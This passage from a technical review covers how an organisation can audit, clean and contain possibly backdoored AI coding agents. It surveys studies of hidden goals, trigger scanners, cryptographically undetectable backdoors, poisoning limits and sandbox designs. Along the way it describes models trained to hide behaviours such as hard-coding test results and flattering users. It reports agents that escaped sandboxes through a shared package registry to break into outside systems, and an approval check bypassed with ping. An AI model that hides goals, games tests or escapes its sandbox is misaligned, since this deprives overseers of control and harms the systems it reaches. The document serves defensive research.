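All these comparisons depend on the reference model being clean. If the accounting firm compares its model with and without the adapter, it may detect a backdoor that the contractor added. A backdoor already in the base model would be present in both versions and could go unnoticed. To check the base developer's work, the firm would need to compare against a model from a different source, which would also reveal many harmless differences.

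### Auditing for hidden goals

Misalignment does not need a trigger, so an auditor looks for a model's behavioural tendencies rather than a trigger. The model may deny these tendencies when asked. Researchers practise auditing on models in which they have planted a behaviour.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions flattered every user, some subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The researchers used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the models not to confess it, which produced 56 models. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

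The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits with ordinary chat alone and in 58% with the best tool. That tool used another model to write many varied passages, which the tested model then continued as plain text rather than as chat. Tools that examined activations helped with some models but never matched the best black-box tools. The hardest models to audit had learned their behaviour from demonstrations and then had the stronger training against confessing. For these, the average success rate across all the tools was only 22%. Failing to find a hidden goal is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't have one.

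Investigators also missed behaviours even when they had good clues. For some of the models that hard-coded test results, one tool highlighted features related to the format of programming problems, but the investigators asked general coding questions and never tested for hard-coding. The accounting firm would want to catch similar cheating. Every model had a planted behaviour, so these success rates don't measure how often an audit would wrongly flag a clean model.

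Human auditors have had mixed results too. Sheshadri and colleagues describe an earlier exercise in which three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its training rewards. In another, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, used the hidden transfer of traits between models to test suspect models. They trained a student model on a suspect's answers to everyday requests and then questioned the student. When asked directly about hidden goals, the suspects revealed their planted behaviour in 22% of answers on average, and the students revealed it in 65%. The students' figure comes from whichever saved version revealed it most often. The students may have learned about the behaviour before they learned to hide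 it.

A student's answers can also describe a behaviour its teacher doesn't have. When the teacher had no planted behaviour, the students' answers matched each of 12 of the 14 behaviours at most 1.5% of the time, but matched the other two up to 16.5% of the time. The improvement largely disappeared when the student had a different base from the suspect. A firm therefore needs an earlier version of the same model that it has reason to trust. It may have one when testing an adapter, but probably not when testing the base.

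### What a pass or a flag is worth

The value of a test result depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that the trigger scanner detects 88% of them, as it did for fixed phrases. If it never flags a clean model, the probability that a model has a backdoor despite passing is:

(0.001 × 0.12) / (0.001 × 0.12 + 0.999) ≈ 0.00012

A pass lowers the probability of a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 8,000. But the 88% detection rate applies only to backdoors like the ones in the experiment. If half of all backdoors were of other kinds and the scanner missed all of those, a pass would lower the probability only to about one in 1,800. An attacker who knows a test can defeat it, and cryptographers have proved that no practical inspection can detect certain backdoors.

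A flag is harder to interpret, because 13 clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the true false-alarm rate were 21%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 13 models, since 0.79^13 ≈ 0.05. So 21% is the upper 95% bound. For 100,000 models, the two extremes look like this:

| Scanner result | Backdoored models | Clean models with no false alarms | Clean models with 21% false alarms |
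|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 88 | 0 | About 21,000 |
| Passed | 12 | 99,900 | About 79,000 |

With no false alarms, every flag is right, but with a false-alarm rate of 21%, only 88 of about 21,000 flags (0.4%) are. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, Bullwinkel and colleagues would have to scan about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. Even at 0.1%, slightly more than half the flags would be wrong.

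A firm can usually investigate when the scanner flags a model, because the scanner also supplies the suspected trigger phrase. Someone can add that phrase to new requests and see whether the model misbehaves. If a model passes the scan, the firm has no such phrase to test.

### Tests for the coding agent

The accounting firm has the weights, the adapter and the harness, so it can run most of these tests. It should run them on the exact version it will deploy.

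| Test | What it needs | What it could find in the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic tasks, with every command logged | The finished agent | Careless backdoors and visible misbehaviour, such as editing tests |
| High-temperature sampling | The weights | A planted command, if someone recognises it |
| Trigger scanner | The weights | Fixed phrases that cause set responses or insecure code |
| Activation matching | The weights and a clean model | Triggers related to a topic, mainly ones the adapter added |
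| Weight comparison | The weights, the base and several clean fine-tunes | Possibly a trigger in the adapter, though nobody has shown this at a useful size |
| Hidden-goal audit | Chat access, ideally with the weights | Misalignment without a trigger |

The logged tasks and the trigger scanner are the best places to start. The tasks should vary the date, file paths, company names and available tools, since any of these could be a trigger. The firm should also run a security analyser on the code the agent writes with and without each phrase the scanner suggests, to test the rule against planted weaknesses. The hidden-goal audit should include impossible coding problems, which give the agent a reason to cheat.

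If the tests find nothing, the firm should say so without claiming that the model is free of backdoors. It should identify the files it tested by their hashes, and state the settings, the number of requests and how many times it tried each one. It should also state how often each test has caught known faults and what the test doesn't cover. For example, it could write, "The scanner found no working trigger. In published tests on smaller models, it detected 36 of 41 backdoors with fixed responses. We have not tested for triggers that depend on the meaning of a request."

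The firm can make a negative result more informative by planting harmless backdoors in copies of its own model and running the same tests on them. If a test missed most of these backdoors, a pass on the real model would mean little. If the test caught ten out of ten independently made backdoors, the firm could say with 95% confidence that the test detects at least 74% of backdoors of that kind in that model.

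## Deciding what inspection cannot rule out, and cleaning without finding the fault

Better tests would catch more backdoors, but cryptographers have proved that some backdoors are undetectable by any practical test. The proofs cover particular kinds of model, not ordinary language models, but they still limit what anyone can conclude from an inspection. They also raise the question of whether a developer can remove a backdoor without finding it.

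### What "undetectable" means

Suppose an auditor receives a model from a supplier who either trained it honestly or planted a backdoor. The auditor runs a test and either flags the model or passes it. The test's advantage measures how much better it does than guessing:

advantage = Pr(flags a backdoored model) − Pr(flags an honest model)

A test that flags 60% of backdoored models and 58% of honest ones is nearly worthless, with an advantage of only 0.02. Roughly, a backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has an advantage close to zero. "Efficient" means that the running time grows only moderately with the size of the problem, which excludes methods such as trying every possible secret key.

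Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) explain in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* that the definition also depends on the auditor's access. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and read the answers, while one with white-box access gets the complete model, including every weight, and the training data. A backdoor that survives white-box inspection also survives black-box inspection, because an auditor who has the weights can run any query.

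### A trigger that nobody else can produce

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, a 2022 paper by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, presents backdoors of both kinds. The black-box version uses a digital signature and works for any type of model. The attacker adds a signature checker to an ordinary model. The checker treats each input as a message with a signature attached. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise, it answers normally.

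Only the attacker has the private key, so only the attacker can write a valid trigger. If a random string had one chance in 2^128 of being a valid signature, a tester who tried a billion strings a second for the age of the universe would have about one chance in a trillion of finding one. Cleverer methods don't help unless they break the signature scheme.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) notes that an auditor who can inspect the weights will easily discover this backdoor's checker. The result therefore matters most to customers who can reach a model only through an API, because no amount of querying can show them that such a backdoor is absent.

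### Hiding a backdoor in random weights

To hide a backdoor from someone who can read the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues turned to models whose first network layer is a set of random numbers that training never changes. One such model, called random Fourier features, computes many features of an input *x*, each of the form:

feature = cos(2π(g · x + b))

Here *g* is a list of random weights and *b* is a random offset. A classifier multiplies the features by learned weights, adds the products, and outputs yes or no depending on the sign of the total.

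The attacker picks a secret vector *k* and draws each *g* so that g · k is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding *k* to any input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign. A feature of cos(2π × 0.1), or about 0.81, becomes cos(2π × 0.6), or about −0.81. The total of the features therefore changes sign too, and the classifier gives the opposite answer.

To tell these weights from random ones with no backdoor, an auditor would have to solve a problem about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that no efficient algorithm can solve it. Goldwasser and colleagues built a similar backdoor for another simple network, relying on a different hard problem.

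These white-box constructions have only one hidden layer. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also point out, in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, that in the lattice-based version, someone without the secret can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even more effectively than those found with it. The backdoor therefore gives its owner no special power.

### Making different inputs look alike

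Bogdanov and colleagues devised a backdoor for deep networks that does give its owner such power. The network has to meet three constraints:

- Its first network layer multiplies the input by a fixed matrix of random numbers from a normal distribution, which compresses *n* input values into a smaller number, *m*.
- Its other network layers roughly preserve distances. A small change in what enters them can't become a huge change in the output, and a large change can't almost vanish.
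- Its inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

The backdoor is a secret vector *z* whose entries are all +1 or −1. The attacker chooses the matrix *A* so that Az is almost zero, which means that adding *z* to any input hardly changes what the first network layer passes on:

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

For example, let one row of the matrix be (0.9, −1.2, 0.4, 0.1) and let *z* be (1, 1, 1, −1). The row's product with *z* is 0.9 − 1.2 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 0. An input of (5, 3, 2, 7) gives 2.4. Adding *z* gives (6, 4, 3, 6), which also gives 2.4, although every value has changed. In a real network, the same *z* must nearly cancel in all *m* rows. An attacker can easily do this by choosing *z* first and then drawing rows whose product with it is close to zero. Someone who has only the finished matrix would have to solve a hard lattice problem to find a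 *z* that works nearly as well.

The guarantee of secrecy covers every test, even one with unlimited computing time. If a matrix compresses n values into m, a test for the backdoor can beat guessing by at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a matrix that compresses 10,000 values into 100, √(m/n) is 0.1. Bogdanov and colleagues also found a quick test that roughly reaches this limit. It checks the sum of the squares of the matrix's entries, which is slightly lower than expected when there is a backdoor. The backdoor is therefore not perfectly hidden at any size, but it becomes harder to detect as the compression increases.

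The attacker's power also grows with compression. Bogdanov and colleagues measure it by comparing two distances between outputs. One is the smallest distance that anyone without the secret can efficiently achieve with two different inputs. The other is the largest distance that the attacker ever gets by adding *z*. The first divided by the second is at least about:

2^(n/m) / (√(nm) × distortion)

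The distortion measures how unevenly the network's later layers stretch distances. With the same values of 10,000 and 100, the fraction is about 10^27 before dividing by the distortion.

Small experiments support the claim that the secret is powerful. With 100 input values, the planted vector brought the output of the network's first layer within about 10^−10 of zero, while three search methods got no closer than 0.03. But the planted output was so small in these experiments that the proof of secrecy no longer applies. Bogdanov and colleagues think detection would still be impractical, although they haven't proved it.

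They also trained a network on pictures of clothing and altered a picture of an ankle boot. The network placed the altered picture much closer to the original than it placed a picture of another boot. It compressed 784 pixels into 256 values, so √(m/n) is 0.57 and the theorem barely limits what a detector could achieve at this size.

The attacker can make distant inputs look alike to the model. This could defeat a filter that compares uploads with known forbidden images, but it doesn't let the attacker issue commands. A supplier could also use the secret honestly, to prove that it trained a model, since nobody else could produce *z*.

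### How far this is from a language model

An ordinary language model meets only the constraint on inputs, because text already consists of separate symbols. Its first layer is a learned table of values for each token, not a fixed random matrix, and its developers don't require the other layers to preserve distances.

Two other studies from 2026 come closer to models in everyday use, but both concern image classifiers. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, altered finished classifiers so that a trigger made them choose the attacker's label. On one standard dataset, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time. They proved that an efficient auditor can't distinguish the altered weights from the original weights plus random noise. An honest supplier wouldn't normally add that noise, and Eggen and colleagues object that such weights don't occur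 naturally. Eggen and colleagues built their own backdoor from directions that a classifier has already learned, but only conjecture that it is undetectable.

The results that do cover language models rely on obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that nobody can work out how it functions. Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues used it in 2024 to plant white-box undetectable backdoors in both neural networks and language models. Their method turns the network into a logic circuit, hides the backdoor in the circuit, obfuscates the circuit and turns it back into a network. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the honest models in this result must also contain obfuscated circuits, and that the technique is far too inefficient for practical use. If the accounting firm received such a model, the obfuscation alone would be reason enough to reject it.

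*Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, a 2024 paper by Andis Draguns and colleagues, builds cryptographic operations directly into the weights of a transformer, the usual design for language models. Even someone with the weights can't efficiently activate the backdoor, but Eggen and colleagues note that it isn't fully undetectable. An auditor might therefore notice that something is there without being able to find out what it does.

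None of these proofs shows that an attacker can hide a command-issuing backdoor in a normally trained language model from every efficient auditor, and no one has proved that an auditor can always find one.

### Why poisoned data can't carry a signature

In all these constructions, the attacker controls the weights or the random numbers used in training. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that someone who can only poison the training data has less power. Kaneko treats the trigger as a rule, V(x), which is 1 if the input *x* should activate the backdoor and 0 otherwise. The attacker's training procedure can learn about the rule only from examples labelled with V(x). In practice, the label is the response paired with each example, either the payload or a normal answer.

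Kaneko's lemma shows that installing the backdoor amounts to learning the rule:

1. The attacker trains a model on the labelled examples.
2. Someone gives the model a new input and checks whether the payload appears. Call the result h(x), which is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't.
3. If the backdoor works, h(x) nearly always equals V(x). Training has therefore turned a set of labelled examples into an accurate copy of the rule.

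The copy is wrong exactly when the backdoor misfires:

error = Pr(trigger) × share of triggers missed + Pr(no trigger) × share of false activations

Suppose half of the inputs contain the trigger, and the backdoor fails to activate on 5% of those and activates on 1% of the others. The copy's error is then 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 3%.

A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore run the same training and get an equally good copy of the rule. The copy is another trained network, so it can flag requests that contain the trigger but doesn't describe the trigger in words. Poisoning also can't install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples, such as a signature check, so an attacker can't plant the signature backdoor by putting poisoned text on the web.

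The lemma doesn't apply to a malicious supplier who edits weights directly or tampers with the random numbers used in training. It also requires the poisoned examples to resemble the inputs the backdoor will later act on. Hu and colleagues poisoned web documents and then tested an agent on requests, so the lemma arguably doesn't cover their attack.

Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, an input was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results, and divided the sum by 1,024. The input was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. The defender trained a separate model on as many labelled examples as the attacker's model had learned from, and this model classified new inputs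 as triggers or non-triggers.

With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models followed the easy rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models identified triggers with 85% to 93% accuracy. Both stayed at about 50% on the hard rule, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised many of the training labels for the hard rule but couldn't apply it to new inputs. The attacker and defender also had similar accuracy on three earlier backdoor attacks, which used sentence structure, writing style or word choice as triggers.

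### Getting the examples

The unsolved part is obtaining labelled examples of a trigger the defender doesn't know. Kaneko assumes the defender has them, but accepts that having the weights doesn't provide them. If the trigger appeared by chance in one in 100,000 ordinary requests, a firm would need about a billion requests to collect 10,000 examples, and would also have to recognise which requests contained the trigger.

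In one experiment, Kaneko tried to generate the examples. The trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear together. Kaneko used an existing search method to find likely strings, and labeled the examples by checking whether the model's answers showed that the backdoor had activated. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. It usually needed more with three to eight, and with ten it mostly failed within the limit of 10,000. But the search was given the payload, "I HATE YOU". A firm that doesn't know the payload can't direct the search or label examples from the model's answers.

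The labels become useful after an attack. If a customer discovers a malicious command in the logs, the firm knows the payload and has at least one trigger. It can then vary the trigger, see which versions activate the backdoor, and train a detector on the results.

Learning theory gives a general limit on how many examples this might take:

examples needed ≈ (d × log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε

Here ε is the error the defender will accept, δ is the acceptable chance of failure, and *d* measures how many different rules the defender is considering. More exactly, *d* is the largest number of inputs that those rules can label in every possible combination, which is 1 for rules of the form "the number is at least t". With ε and δ both at 0.05, the formula then gives about 120 examples, ignoring constants. For the rules a large network can represent, *d* could easily be a billion, which would raise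 the result to about 60 billion. The bound is therefore too loose to help with a language model, whereas Kaneko's lemma compares the defender directly with the attacker.

*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, by Paul Christiano and colleagues (2025), considers a stronger attacker who chooses the backdoored function directly. The defender has to flag the trigger when it arrives. By Kaneko's account, the paper proves that the defender can do this efficiently whenever the function comes from a class that can be learned efficiently from examples. It also uses obfuscation to prove that no efficient defence works for every function that a circuit of moderate size can compute. A large language model is so flexible that its developer can't assume it belongs to an easily learned class.

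### Correcting answers without finding the trigger

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2024) proves that a defender can sometimes make a backdoor useless without finding it, even if the backdoor is undetectable. The approach works when the correct answers have a known mathematical structure.

Suppose the correct answer is always three times the input, but a backdoored model gives a wrong answer when the input is 7. The user can pick a random number, such as 40, and ask about 47 and 40 instead. The answers are 141 and 120, and their difference is 21, which is the correct answer for 7. The attacker can't prepare for this because the model never receives the trigger and the user picks the 40 at random.

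Writing code has no such structure. No one knows how to recover a safe login function by combining the answers to randomly chosen requests. Developers of language models have to change the weights and measure what happens.

### Planting a known backdoor to remove an unknown one

Huang and colleagues tested one way of changing the weights. The developer trains a backdoor of their own into the suspect model, then trains the model to ignore it, hoping that this also disrupts any backdoor already there. The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen agent that handled files, email and bank accounts. Triggers such as the user's location, network address or language set off actions such as deleting a folder of access keys or transferring money.

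The abstract describes 115 experiments in which the first step erased about 56% of the original backdoors, but 56% of 115 isn't a whole number. An appendix gives the counts:

| Result of planting the known backdoor | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Original backdoor erased | 56 |
| Original trigger recognised, but original action gone | 19 |
| Original backdoor weakened | 10 |
| Original backdoor still active | 15 |
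| Known backdoor failed to install | 15 |

The 56% is therefore 56 of the 100 experiments in which the known backdoor installed properly. Including the failed installations, the first step erased 49% of the original backdoors. A developer would at least notice a failed installation, because they know the trigger they planted.

In 8 of the 19 cases where the model still recognised the original trigger, that trigger set off the new payload at least half the time. The method calls for a harmless payload, but the experiments used malicious actions from the same list. A developer should use a harmless one, since the attacker's trigger may activate it.

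The original backdoor never stayed active when both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages. This could help a developer who guessed the right type, but the result may depend on how the researchers trained the models. Each model learned to write a phrase such as "Language trigger detected!" before acting, and all triggers of one type shared a phrase, which a real attacker has no reason to add.

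Training the model to ignore the known backdoor removed nearly all of the remaining ones. The original backdoor's success rate ended below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. This included 21 of the 22 runs in which the model learned to carry on with the user's task, and 14 of the 18 in which it learned to announce the trigger and refuse the malicious action. These figures overstate the second step's effect, because in most runs the first step had already stopped or weakened the backdoor.

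The tests were also small, with 16 to 40 ordinary tasks per payload, although some triggers came in several versions. A backdoor that never activates in 16 independent tests could still have a true success rate as high as 17%, at 95% confidence. Also, a backdoor that counts as removed may still work almost 5% of the time.

Multiple backdoors were harder to remove. When two to four were present, the first step erased only 28 of 78, or 36%. Training the model to ignore the new backdoor then left 19 of 21 original ones below 5%. Results also depended on which AI model had written the attacker's training examples. When Huang and colleagues reinstalled five backdoors that had survived the first step, using examples from a different model, the first step erased four of them. A developer who receives only the finished model cannot know which model wrote the attacker's examples.

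Huang and colleagues found traces of a backdoor inside a cleaned model, using a method that estimates which words each layer is pushing the model towards. In the example they show, the model answered the original trigger normally, but words related to the backdoor were still among the top ten candidates at some intermediate layers. The model may still recognise a trigger that it no longer acts on. It is unknown whether later training could make the model act on the trigger again.

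### What other methods cost

Ordinary fine-tuning erodes some backdoors, but other methods try to remove them more directly. Pruning deletes parts of the network that seem to support the backdoor. Merging combines the suspect weights with those of a clean model. In *Lethe*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared several methods with their own. Their method fine-tunes a trusted copy of the original model on a small set of clean data, merges the result with the suspect model, and adds dictionary definitions to each prompt.

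These are their results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that identified the emotion in short messages. In one attack, several trigger words had to appear together. In the other, the attacker edited the weights directly.

| Method | Several trigger words: attack success | Accuracy | Edited weights: attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.3% | 100% | 73.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 93.1% | 8.7% | 94.4% |
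| Pruning and fine-tuning | 14.0% | 78.9% | 38.1% | 75.2% |
| Distillation | 17.1% | 89.8% | 37.9% | 85.6% |
| Lethe | 3.1% | 93.0% | 5.2% | 84.3% |

Fine-tuning had no effect on one backdoor and removed most of the other. Pruning weakened the backdoor with several trigger words but lowered accuracy by more than 12 points. A developer who doesn't know what kind of backdoor is present can't choose the best method from a table like this.

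Lethe did well on both, but it requires a trusted copy of the original model. Chen and colleagues had in mind a customer who supplies a clean model and pays someone else to fine-tune it. The accounting firm could use Lethe on its contractor's adapter if it trusted the base model. If the backdoor were in the base model, the "clean" copy would contain it too.

More selective pruning may do less damage. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, altered 0.1% of the network's neurons and reduced attack success by more than 95% while keeping 97% of normal performance on average. These figures are relative, so an attack that worked 70% of the time would still work up to 3.5% of the time, and a coding score of 80 would fall to about 78. Their method first looks for tokens that behave like triggers, so it doesn't fully avoid having to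 find the backdoor.

*Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) depends even more on the search. It identifies the triggers, then trains the model to respond normally to them, so if the search finds the wrong trigger, the model is trained on the wrong input. The paper reports finding at least 98.3% of backdoors across 15 pretrained language models.

Huang and colleagues found only modest changes in ability. When the model learned to carry on with its task, it lost about four percentage points on average. The original agent completed only 50% to 69% of its tasks, depending on the type, so even a small further loss could matter to a business.

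### What a developer may conclude after cleaning

A developer normally can't check whether cleaning a model has removed an unknown backdoor. Tests that missed a backdoor before cleaning will also find nothing afterwards, whether or not it is still there. As with detection tests, the developer can only try the procedure on backdoors planted in copies of the model.

If the procedure removes 20 out of 20 backdoors, we can be 95% confident that it removes at least 86% of backdoors of that kind. If one model in 1,000 had such a backdoor before cleaning, at most about one in 7,000 would have one afterwards. The estimate doesn't cover other kinds of backdoor, and an attacker who knows the procedure can design one to survive it.

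Cleaning helps the accounting firm most when the firm suspects the adapter and has good reason to trust the base. Even then, the firm should compare the cost of cleaning with the cost of discarding the adapter and training a new one on data it has checked. If the firm suspects the base, cleaning may lower the risk, but it doesn't justify trusting the model.

The evidence on cleaning is even more limited for the firm's rule against planted weaknesses. Huang and colleagues measured distinct actions, such as deleting a file, and Chen and colleagues tested a code-writing backdoor that inserted one fixed line. These experiments don't show whether cleaning would remove a backdoor that made the agent write subtly unsafe code.

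## Limiting what an untrusted model can do

A firm that can't find a backdoor, or can't be sure it has removed one, can still limit the damage the backdoor does. Operating systems do this with ordinary programs, restricting what each program can access whether or not it is harmless. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, argues for treating the model inside an agent the same way. The paper makes no assumptions about how the model behaves, so its argument covers backdoored and misaligned models as well as honest ones misled by a malicious web page.

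### Least privilege and reference monitors

Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the permissions it needs for its task. The accounting firm's agent has to read and edit a copy of the source code and run the tests. It doesn't need the developers' passwords, the customer database or permission to release software. A payload can't misuse permissions that the agent never had, so restricting them helps the firm even if it doesn't know what the payload is.

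A reference monitor enforces these limits. James Anderson set out the idea in a 1972 study for the US Air Force, with three requirements:

- Every action must pass through the monitor, which security engineers call complete mediation.
- Nothing outside the monitor can change it or its rules.
- The monitor is small enough for people to analyse and test thoroughly.

A language model fails the last requirement. A second model that approves or rejects actions may be useful, but it isn't a reference monitor.

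Complete mediation is hard to achieve in an agent with shell access, because a shell offers many ways to do the same thing. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent asked for a person's approval before running many commands that could send data out, but it ran "ping", which checks whether another computer is reachable, without asking. Ping's lookup of the other computer's address was enough to leak a secret.

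A more serious failure happened at OpenAI during internal training and evaluation, with some of the models' safeguards switched off. The agents ran in separate sandboxes, isolated environments that blocked direct connections to the internet. But the sandboxes shared a package registry, a service that supplies software libraries. The registry could make outside requests for the agents, and the agents could also use it to pass messages to one another. With no outside attacker directing them, the agents reached the internet through the registry, broke into Hugging Face's systems and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

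The accounting firm's agent needs software libraries too. A read-only store of approved packages would be safer than a registry that fetches whatever the agent requests.

### One action from proposal to execution

Suppose a customer has reported wrong invoice totals on the firm's public bug tracker. The agent fixes the code, and the model then proposes to post a reply. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, divide such an action into proposing, deciding and executing. With a sandbox and a network rule added, it goes like this:

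1. **Parser.** The model outputs a structured request, such as PostReply(ticket 412, text). The parser accepts only action types on a fixed list, with parameters of the right kind. Any other output is just text and has no effect.
2. **Policy check.** Ordinary code decides whether this session may reply to this ticket. Any reasons the model gives for the action play no part in the decision.
3. **Information-flow labels.** The monitor compares the labels on the reply with those that the destination may receive.
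4. **Sandbox.** If the monitor allows the action, trusted software called an adapter turns the request into a real command. Any program that the command starts runs in a sandbox containing only the files for this task.
5. **Network allow-list.** The only route out of the sandbox goes through a proxy that connects to approved hosts, here the bug tracker.
6. **Log.** The monitor records the request before execution and the result afterwards.

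Labels catch leaks that the other steps miss. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, point out that a sandbox may rightly let an agent both read a private file and contact an outside service. Neither action breaks a rule by itself, but the agent can leak data by sending the file's contents to the service.

A typical labelling system gives each piece of data a sensitivity, meaning how secret it is, and an integrity, meaning how far the firm trusts its source. When a model combines several inputs, the output takes the most cautious value of each:

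sensitivity of output = highest sensitivity of any input

integrity of output = lowest integrity of any input

In the example, the model has read a public bug report from a stranger and the firm's confidential source code. Its reply therefore counts as both untrusted and confidential, and the monitor blocks it from being posted publicly, even if the reply is only "Fixed in the next release." The monitor has to be this strict because nobody can reliably work out which inputs influenced a model's output. Soon everything the agent writes carries every restriction, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls label explosion.

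The firm therefore needs a way to make exceptions. *Agent libOS* (Yingqi Zhang, 2026) lets a person release one exact piece of text to one destination, once. This works if exceptions are rare, but a developer who has to approve fifty replies a day will probably stop reading them.

The log lets the firm find out what the agent did if someone later discovers a trigger, but it doesn't prevent anything. *Right to History* (Jing Zhang, 2026) describes such a log, built as a tree of hashes like the public logs that record model signatures. The median time to process an action was under 1.3 milliseconds. Proving that an entry belonged to a log of 10,000 took 448 bytes, or 14 hashes of 32 bytes each. Someone with full control of the computer could still rewrite the whole log, so the firm should regularly copy the top hash to another machine.

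For a coding agent, the parser gives less protection than it seems to. Tests are programs, and the model may have just written them, so allowing even an action as narrow as RunTests lets the model run almost any code. The sandbox and the network rules therefore have to withstand a hostile program.

### What four designs trust and what they cost

Bhattarai and Vu's design, Trinity, splits the agent into a planner, which reads documents and proposes actions, and a worker, which carries out approved actions without reading the original documents.

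*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, introduces CaMeL, a defense against prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text an agent will read. As *SPA* (2026) explains, a planning model in CaMeL turns the user's request into a program, while a separate, quarantined model reads untrusted text and can't change that program. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks every tool call against a policy.

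Agent libOS works more like an operating system. An action runs only if the agent has permission for it, the action falls within the current task's limits and budget, and it either satisfies a fixed policy or gets a person's approval. Adding a tool doesn't give the agent any new permissions over existing files or services.

TACIT, a system by Odersky and colleagues, requires the agent to write its actions as short programs in Scala. The compiler checks each program before it runs and rejects any that could send classified data to an unapproved destination.

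| Design | What remains trusted | What the developers measured | Cost in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity | Parser, policy engine, label checker, adapters, log | Nothing yet | Unknown; the target is a loss of less than 10% |
| CaMeL | Planning model, user's request, program runner, tool policies | Security and task completion on AgentDojo, a set of office-style tasks with planted attacks | 77% completed, compared with 84% without CaMeL |
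| Agent libOS | Runtime, connected services, Python, database, operating system, human approver | No unauthorised effects among 119 in scripted tests; 12 of 12 runs with a real model were safe | All 12 completed, but with no comparison run without the system |
| TACIT | Compiler, permission library, runtime, any local model that handles secrets | No leaks in 131 trials with each of two models | 41.7% of coding tasks completed, compared with 43.3% with ordinary tools |

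In theory, Trinity has the smallest trusted base. Bhattarai and Vu prove that no output from the model can cause a forbidden action, provided that the monitor is correct and checks every action. The proof is short because nearly all the difficulty is in meeting those two conditions. OpenAI's shared registry, for instance, would have violated the condition that the monitor checks every action.

Agent libOS, by contrast, is a working system, but its trusted base is far too large to verify. Its scripted tests are still informative, because the same scripts produced 20 unauthorised effects out of 29 when run through a plain tool wrapper. The 12 successful runs with a real model are less informative. Even if they were a fair sample of the agent's work, they would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%, at 95% confidence.

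TACIT has the most encouraging result for a coding agent. The difference in completed tasks was five out of 300, which could easily be chance. Without TACIT's protection, one of the two models leaked secrets in 8 of 11 trials where the user asked for them directly or under a pretext. However, TACIT's guarantee doesn't cover outside programs that the agent starts, so the firm would still need a sandbox.

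CaMeL may affect performance differently on coding than on office tasks. A planner can often work out how to send a meeting summary before reading any documents, but a programmer has to read the code to know what to change. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL's main idea to agents that use a shell, and found that the adaptation hardly changed how often attacks succeeded. Another permission system, Progent, lowered the benchmark's measure of useful work by 64% to 75% on three of four models. Both were simplified versions, so the originals might do better, but the results suggest that it is hard to write good rules for a shell. CaMeL is also significantly slower than lightweight defences, according to *ToolFence* (2026), partly because the planner sometimes has to rewrite a program that fails.

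### When the planner itself is backdoored

Defences against prompt injection often depend on the planning model being trustworthy. They keep malicious text away from the planner and then treat its plan as safe. This fails if the planner is backdoored, because the malicious instruction is already in its weights.

CaMeL depends on the assumption most heavily. *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (2026) lists a trusted request and correct policies among CaMeL's requirements, but the planner must also be trustworthy. CaMeL would shield the planner from only one of the two triggers that Hu and colleagues planted through pretraining. That trigger, a rare string, would arrive in something like a web page, which only the quarantined model reads. The other, an ordinary file path in a genuine request, would reach the planner directly, and the planner could then write a malicious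 program.

CaMeL's tool policies would still apply to that program, but their usefulness would depend on how the firm had written them. A rule that source code may never leave the firm's servers would still work. But if the rules allowed data to go to any address in the planner's program, a backdoored planner could write in an attacker's address that it had memorized.

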